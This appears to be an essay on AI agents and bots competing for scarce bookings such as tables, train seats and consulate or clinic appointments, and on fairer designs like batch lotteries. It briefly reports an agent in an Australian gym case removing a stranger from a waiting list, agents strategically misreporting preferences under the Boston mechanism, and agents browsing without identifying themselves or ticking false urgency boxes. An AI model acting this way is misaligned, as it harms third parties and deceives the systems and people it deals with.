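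Meta's argument is reasonable for a shop with plenty of shoes. If the shop turns away the agent, it may lose a sale and leave the customer without shoes she could have had. But when a restaurant has one table left, someone else will take it if the agent doesn't, so accepting the agent means refusing another customer, possibly one who was booking by hand. For scarce slots, the argument works only if the person behind the agent has no other way to compete, which may be true of the blind man.

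Meta doesn't always follow it, either. In October 2026, its security system suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings Coalition, a protest group, during a nationwide day of demonstrations. Meta said a tool based on Claude had been reading pages at about four times the normal rate, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension*. Meta apologized for the mistake. The software was reading on behalf of a real customer, but Meta's filter couldn't detect that, and neither could India's railway.

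An Amazon spokesperson says agents "should operate openly" and respect a company's decision about whether to take part, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. Amazon also accused Muse of capturing customers' passwords. Meta says the passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them but not see them.

Amazon has the better case on whether agents should identify themselves. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* quotes Meta as saying that when Muse browses, it "will appear as your activity." A booking site that can't recognize agents can't slow them to human speed, count how many slots they take or make an exception for a disabled user. But sites can easily turn away agents that identify themselves, so developers have little reason to identify theirs until sites promise something in return, such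 as slower but reliable access.

Sites also have mixed motives. Perplexity says Amazon wants people to keep seeing its advertisements, and Engadget notes that Amazon has its own agent, which buys from other companies' websites.

### Who gets an approved channel?

Many companies are settling the dispute by choosing which agents to let in. The retailer Target has approved its own agent and those of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, according to Inc. Russia. Infobae reports that Yelp admits agents whose makers pay for its data. Meta has made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, and with British companies including Sainsbury's and easyJet.

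An approved channel can widen access. If a bus driver can book through the free version of a popular chatbot, she doesn't need to write a script, share a password or risk losing her account. Approved agents may also compete with each other on more equal terms, because the site can give them all the same information at the same speed.

Among bot builders, though, this arrangement favors large companies. A volunteer like Huge Ma, who built a vaccine finder for $50, couldn't negotiate with every clinic or pay for a data license. Neither could a charity that wanted to make an agent for blind patients. Small tools like these have often reached people whom large companies overlooked, such as the newcomers who spoke no German and used Berlin's appointment finder.

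If platforms choose among agents, companies could also end up competing to buy an advantage, as critics of bots worry individuals will. If a restaurant platform released tables to one company's agent a second before the others, that company's customers would almost always get them. None of the reported agreements includes such a head start, but American Express cardholders already get priority on Resy, so the idea is plausible.

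An open standard would avoid some of these problems. The National Payments Corporation of India is building what it calls a Unified Agent Protocol, which Kawale describes as a way to verify agents and limit their behavior. If any developer could qualify by meeting published conditions, a site could admit a charity's agent on the same terms as Meta's. Shopify has partly done this by opening its network of online stores to AI agents. The benefits of a standard would depend heavily on the cost of qualifying and on who could withdraw approval. Target, for instance, can change its list at any time.

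### What developers tell their agents to do

AI developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of these rules are relevant to people who lose a slot to a bot. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should act as a conscientious professional would, which includes following relevant laws and policies, staying within what it has been authorized to do, and not harming or deceiving third parties on a user's behalf. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says agents should stay within a scope of action agreed with the user, limit side effects and tell the user about them.

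What the agent did in the Australian gym case would be wrong under either set of rules, because removing a stranger from a waiting list was a harmful side effect that nobody had approved. The rules give much less guidance on ordinary competition for a table. Booking an open slot leaves someone else without it, whether a person or a bot makes the booking, and an assistant that refused to disadvantage anyone could never book anything scarce. The case is clearer when a site's terms ban bots. A conscientious human assistant who knew of the ban would at least tell her employer about it before going ahead.

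Meta's published safeguards for Muse mainly protect its user. Axios reports that a separate system called Sentinel decides whether to allow each action, block it or ask the user first. Users can approve a task in advance, for one service or a limited period, and Muse can then complete low-risk steps without asking again. That would suit a nurse who can't answer messages on the ward while Muse books an appointment, but it does nothing for the patient who would otherwise have had that slot.

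Before the launch, Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme for Muse with Britain's data protection regulator, and the country's competition regulator said it had secured fairer terms of use. The Insider's account of these talks does not cover how often an agent may check a booking page.

Yet a developer could do most for other people by limiting how often its agents check. An agent that checks Resy every four-tenths of a second, or keeps reloading a railway site after 30 refusals, may be well within the task its user set. A developer could have its agents check no more often than a site permits, hold one booking per request and stop when a site turns them away. Stopping when turned away would have left Kawale without a seat to Pune, and a company whose agent stopped that easily could lose customers to one whose agent kept trying.

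## Can a booking system give the same access without bots?

An office that hands out appointments can stop giving slots to the fastest request without waiting for AI developers to slow their agents down. If a different booking system would give the care worker and the blind man a fair chance without bots, the argument that bots equalize access is much weaker, because they would only be making up for a fault the office could fix itself.

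### A draw instead of a race

The German Foreign Office asked economists for help after resellers took over visa appointments at its consulates in the Middle East, according to the American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021). The economists' answer was a batch lottery, which Hakimov and colleagues call a batch system in the version of their research published in 2021. It works like this:

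1. The office announces a batch of slots and a period for requests, such as a day or a week.
2. Anyone who wants a slot sends one request in their own name at any time during that period. The system deletes duplicates.
3. When the period ends, everyone gets a slot if there are enough. If there aren't, the computer draws names at random.
4. If a winner cancels, the slot goes into a later draw.
5. Staff check at the appointment that the person in front of them is the one who won.

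A request sent in the first second has the same chance as one sent on the final evening. The warehouse worker, who loses $20 of pay whenever she tries to book at 8 a.m., can send her request from home on Sunday without losing any pay. The blind man can take four minutes or much longer to fill in the form without reducing his chance.

A reseller has nothing to offer in such a draw. When slots are first come, first served, he can book them under invented names, find customers, then cancel each slot and rebook it in a customer's name before anyone else notices. In the draw, a cancelled slot goes back into the pool, and he can't choose who gets it. He can enter a customer's real name, but if 20 people want 15 slots, she has a 75% chance, the same as if she had entered herself for free. If he adds 80 requests under invented names, everyone's chance falls to 15%, including his customers'.

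The system needs the draw, the cancellation rule and the identity check together. If the office stopped rebooking but kept appointments first-come, first-served, people would give their names to the fastest reseller in advance. If it held a draw without checking identities, a reseller could enter thousands of names and sell the appointments he won. Hakimov and colleagues mention that Apple added identity checks after resellers in China began taking its free repair appointments, but it kept booking first-come, first-served, so speed still decided who got one.

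A refundable deposit is a simpler remedy, but it is much less effective on its own. In an example by Hakimov and colleagues, 20 people compete for 15 slots that are worth between 10 and 100 to them, and the office asks for a deposit of 2. A reseller who pays 100 to set up can still charge 28 per slot and expect a profit of 259. In a draw with the same deposit, he would have no customers and lose the 100.

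### The laboratory test

To test whether people behave as the theory predicts, Hakimov and colleagues recruited 240 participants in Berlin and split them into groups of six, in which one person played a reseller and five played appointment seekers. Each round had four slots. All five seekers needed a slot in half the rounds, and only three did in the other half. A slot was worth between 50 and 100 points to each seeker.

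The reseller could stay out or pay 150 points to enter the market and set a price. Seekers then chose whether to buy from the reseller or apply on their own. Each group played 40 rounds in blocks of five, first under the race, then under the draw, then under both again. The table shows the last five rounds under each system. The seekers' payoffs take into account that one of five seekers had to miss out when demand was high.

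| System | Seekers for four slots | Resellers who entered | Seekers' average payoff (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 79% | 37 |
| First come, first served | 3 | 47% | 55 |
| Batch lottery | 5 | 20.5% | 69 |
| Batch lottery | 3 | 7.5% | 74 |

Seekers could expect at most 75 points on average, and under the draw they got nearly that many. Resellers made money only in the race with high demand, but they took a while to learn this. In the draw with high demand, 29 of the 40 resellers entered the first round and 6 entered the last. Resellers returned when the race resumed halfway through the experiment, so they hadn't just lost interest.

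With high demand, both systems filled about 90% of the slots. The seekers did better under the draw mainly because they kept the money they would have paid the reseller. One advantage of the race with a reseller was that the slots went more often to the people who valued them most. In the laboratory, those were the people with a higher number on their screen. Outside the laboratory, the people who will pay a reseller most are often the richest, and Hakimov and colleagues don't think public offices should allocate appointments that way.

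The experiment is about resellers, so it can't show directly what a draw does for a night-shift nurse. Nobody in it had a personal bot, slept through a release or struggled with a form. Even in the race, the computer randomly allocated any slots the reseller left among the seekers who had applied for themselves, so no seeker was faster than another. The argument that a draw helps people who can't watch a screen rests on how long they have to submit a request, more than on how people behave. I trust that argument, provided that people hear about the draw.

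### What would a personal bot add?

When 100 people want one slot, a random draw gives each of them a 1% chance, however fast their bots are. The care worker would have a better chance if she were the only one with a bot, but the draw gives her the same chance as if everyone had an equally good bot, without the extra traffic.

In a badly designed draw, a bot could still improve a patient's chances by saving her the effort of entering repeatedly. Suppose a clinic holds a draw every week, each entrant has a 10% chance of winning, and people who lose have to enter again. A patient whose bot enters every week has a 65% chance of winning at least once in ten weeks. A patient who remembers to enter in only five of those weeks has a 41% chance. The clinic can close this gap by carrying losing requests forward until the patient wins or withdraws.

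Friends can also improve their chances by entering separately for something they will share. Suppose 100 groups of four want ten campsites. Half the groups use agents that enter all four members, and the other half enter once. That makes 250 entries, and a group that entered four times has about a 16% chance, compared with 4% for a group that entered once. The park can prevent this by asking for the names of everyone in the party and accepting each name only once.

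Most people care which slot they get. Hagenbach and Kübler suggest letting applicants rank the slots they could use. The computer then takes people in random order and gives each their highest-ranked slot that is still open. The nurse can list her free mornings in order of preference, and she has no reason to lie about them because her list doesn't affect when her turn comes.

Other ranking rules reward lying, and AI agents are good at it. Under the Boston mechanism, which some school districts have used, each place goes first to people who ranked it first. Someone who ranks a popular Tuesday appointment first and doesn't get it may find that her second choice has already gone to people who ranked that one first, so she might do better to put her second choice at the top. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents? (2026)* found that AI agents misreported their preferences extensively under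 this rule, but that rules which make honesty the best strategy worked as intended, even more consistently than they do with people. A clinic that chose a rule that rewards lying would again give an advantage to people with clever agents.

A draw can also reach people bots don't help. Someone without a smartphone can phone the clinic on any day or fill in a card at the desk, and staff can add their name to the same pool.

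### Waiting lists in practice

The German missions in Turkey assign short-stay visa appointments by queue rather than by lottery. Since March 18, 2024, applicants have registered on a free waiting list and received a date later, strictly in order of registration, according to the law firm EIG Law. They no longer have to search for open appointments. Turkish Minute reports that the embassy told a Turkish newspaper the system stops service providers from reserving large numbers of appointments, but the embassy is not a neutral judge of its own system.

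A shift worker can register on such a list at midnight, and after that, a bot can't help her or anyone else. This works when the list is always open and everyone on it will eventually get a date. For campsites on a holiday weekend, people would just race to join the list when it opens, as partly happens with the Chinese railway's waitlist.

Waiting lists can also be very long. Visaguard, a German law firm, says that embassy lists delay careers and family reunions for months or even years, and sees them as an admission that an embassy is understaffed. Its clients are people stuck on the lists, so it probably sees the worst cases. Hakimov and colleagues add that people join lists early in case they need something later. In Stockholm, where the wait for a rental apartment had reached 20 years, parents were putting newborn babies on the list. An agent that signs its user up for every available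 list would make this habit much more common.

Berlin's immigration office took its booking calendar offline. Resellers had been offering appointments there on several websites, including one designed to look like the official site, according to The Local. Applicants now send a contact form and upload their documents, according to IamExpat's *Berlin Ausländerbehörde introduces new appointment booking system*. This leaves no slots to grab, but newcomers need to have their documents ready and be able to scan them.

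### A lottery with 33 appointments

The Czech embassy in New Delhi has also tried a lottery. In August 2019 it introduced online booking for people from six South Asian countries applying for permits to work in the Czech Republic. It offered 73 appointments a month and could not handle the volume of applications, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen. In December it switched to a lottery, with only 33 appointments for January through March, according to BAL's *Czech consulate in New Delhi introduces lottery based appointment system*.

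Fragomen told its clients that their chances in the lottery were minimal. It advised employers to use special government programs for key staff and highly qualified workers, such as scientists. These programs bypassed the lottery and took 30 to 45 working days instead of 60 to 90. So the lottery treated people equally only if they couldn't use the programs, like a welder whose employer didn't qualify.

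No booking rule could have made 33 appointments enough for many people. Supply also differs greatly between consulates. DeZIM's *Long waits or no appointments at all* (2025) analyzed more than 16,000 requests for German visa appointments and found that people in poorer countries wait longer and are less likely to get one. A perfectly fair lottery in each city would not change that inequality.

### Extra chances and reserved slots

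A lottery with equal odds can be hard on people who keep losing. Keiwan Wind suggested to Isaacs that booking systems give more weight to people who have tried before without success. Hakimov and colleagues propose doing this by giving each applicant one lottery ticket for every period they have waited.

The table shows how much this helps in the earlier example of a clinic with 100 patients waiting, and ten new patients and ten appointments each week. It gives the approximate share of patients who still have no appointment.

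| Weeks since joining | Equal draw | One ticket per week waited |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 82% |
| 10 | 39% | 49% |
| 20 | 15% | 6% |
| 30 | 6% | 0.2% |

The average wait is still ten weeks. Newcomers wait longer, and hardly anyone waits half a year. But giving people tickets for waiting rewards those whose agents enter them before they need an appointment, so a clinic might count only the weeks since a doctor referred each patient.

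Wind would also give weight to accessibility needs and, where it makes sense, to living nearby, and would protect a share of slots for local people. Reserving slots can give people the same average chance as a single equal draw if the office knows whom to reserve them for. Suppose ten slots open, and 60 people can watch for them but 40 can't. If the office keeps four slots for a draw among the 40 and lets the 60 race for the other six, the average chance in both groups is 10%. But if 30 of the watchers also get into the reserved draw, the chance in that draw falls to 5.7%. If the office instead puts all ten slots and all 100 people into one draw, it doesn't have to decide who is really unable to watch.

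Medical need is harder to leave out. Hakimov and colleagues suggest extra tickets for urgent cases, but someone then has to establish which cases are urgent. If a form merely asks, an agent told to get the earliest appointment can improve its user's chances by ticking the box, even when the case isn't urgent. Suppose 100 people apply for one appointment, urgent cases get five tickets instead of one, and 99 applicants claim to be urgent. Each of them has about a 1% chance, while the one honest applicant has about 0.2%. A nurse or doctor therefore has to review the claims, which takes time away from seeing patients.

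### Giving every agent the same budget

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a more ambitious system, a market in which personal agents bid for shared resources with a special currency. Everyone's agent starts with the same amount, so a rich user can't outbid a poor one. In one example, two users want the same holiday accommodation on the same date, and one user's agent gives way in return for currency that it can spend on something its user cares about more.

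The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose envy test counts a division of resources as fair if nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. Say the nurse and the consultant each have 100 credits. She bids 70 for an early clinic appointment and 30 for a campsite, and he bids 40 and 60. She gets the appointment and has 30 credits left, and he gets the campsite and has 40 left. If their bids reflect what each thing is worth to them, neither would want to swap.

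A booking system can give everyone an equal budget to bid with, so that people can show which bookings matter most to them. Neither a race nor a simple lottery allows this, and a lottery might give each person the wrong booking. If the bidding stays open long enough, speed doesn't matter.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their scheme. A more capable agent may bid more skillfully with the same budget, and people who don't have or want an agent are left out unless there is another way to take part. The retired man at the library computer would have to learn to bid for a skin examination. Someone with three illnesses would also have to spread the same credits over more appointments than someone with one. The scheme seems better suited to campsites and restaurant tables than to clinics, and nobody has yet run it for either.

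### Where a draw works badly

A lottery is fair only if each person has one entry. If 100 real applicants enter and one person adds 900 invented accounts, that person has a 90% chance of winning any given place. Public offices can deal with this at little extra cost, since staff already look at a passport or health card. It is harder at stadiums. FIFA used a lottery for tickets to the 2018 World Cup, and resale continued. Hakimov and colleagues explain that organizers often announce identity checks but don't carry them out, perhaps because of the cost or because they want a full stadium. They suggest checking a few people at random and turning away anyone whose name doesn't match the ticket.

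Doing without identity checks can be hard on people with little money. Odahara (2026), in *Reversing Reserve Logic*, models how an office could allocate a slot when it can't trust the number of accounts. Every account puts down a deposit, and only the highest can win. When competition is moderate, the office keeps the deposit. When the second-highest deposit is unusually large, the office keeps the highest deposit but gives the slot to nobody, because such a large rival deposit suggests that the top bidder is an automated buyer. This can deter the buyer, but someone who can't tie up much cash has a poor chance of winning and may lose the deposit too. Most people would find it much easier to show a passport.

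Draws also take time. Hagenbach and Kübler think a week might be suitable for collecting requests for French residence permits. Someone with a painful tooth can't wait a week to learn that she lost, and a weekly draw can't fill a 9 a.m. appointment that a patient cancels at 7 a.m. that day. For such cancellations, a clinic could keep a list of people who have said which short-notice slots they would accept, and draw from it as soon as one opens. The care worker would get the benefit of a cancellation bot without having one. Real emergencies need a person to decide who goes first.

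More people will enter a draw if entering is easier. If agents enter everyone who is mildly curious about a single campsite, 100 applicants may become 400, and the chance of someone who badly wants it falls from 1% to 0.25%. The nuisance of a race keeps some casual applicants away, but it also keeps away people who can't stop work to book, such as a warehouse worker. Limiting how many draws a person can enter each season would be a kinder way to discourage casual entries, as would making winners who don't turn up sit out the next few draws.

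Private businesses may not want such a system. Hakimov and colleagues point out that restaurants don't necessarily care how their tables are allocated and might prefer the customers who will pay most. A restaurant that wants to keep its regulars has no reason to hold a draw. Public clinics, consulates and parks, however, are meant to be open to everyone.

A draw also lets the office count everyone who asked and failed, which it can't do with a race, and add staff where the need is greatest. Hagenbach and Kübler warn that an office holding a list of names in advance could also use it to pick the applicants it prefers, so the draw needs some outside check.

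### What can someone do while the race continues?

A lottery would be a better system, but the nurse can't introduce one at her clinic, and it would be odd to tell her to go without an appointment until the clinic does. If the clinic did adopt a lottery, though, she would lose her excuse for breaking its rules with a bot, since she could enter the draw like everyone else.

Before using software, she can ask for another way to book, but some offices refuse. The German Foreign Office's *Booking an appointment for visa purposes*, which covers visa appointments in Nigeria, rules out booking by phone or email and says that requests for special appointments have no chance. It advises applicants to check the website regularly for cancelled dates. An office that tells people to keep checking and offers no alternative has little reason to complain about a script that checks every few minutes for someone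 who is at work. It could still fairly object to one that checks every second or books several dates at once.

In France she could also go to court. In June 2020 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, considered the situation of foreigners who can book only through a prefecture's website and fail after several attempts. Hagenbach and Kübler explain that applicants who want a tribunal to get them an appointment must prove that they tried for weeks. A batch lottery would give them a receipt for each request, but in a race they have to collect the proof themselves. A script that only saves dated screenshots of the fully booked calendar could help them do this without taking a slot from anyone, though a judge might not accept screenshots taken by a script.

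If she does let a bot book for her, her chance in an equal draw is a rough measure of how much she can fairly take. In a draw among all 100 people, she would have a 1% chance at each slot. If she competed against 60 people booking by hand, a bot no faster than they are would give her a 1.6% chance, which is fairly close.

She should also tell the clinic that she couldn't get an appointment without the bot. No-shows helped alert the German Foreign Office to the trouble at its consulates, but a clinic gets no such warning if every patient arrives on time, even if many of them needed a bot to book.
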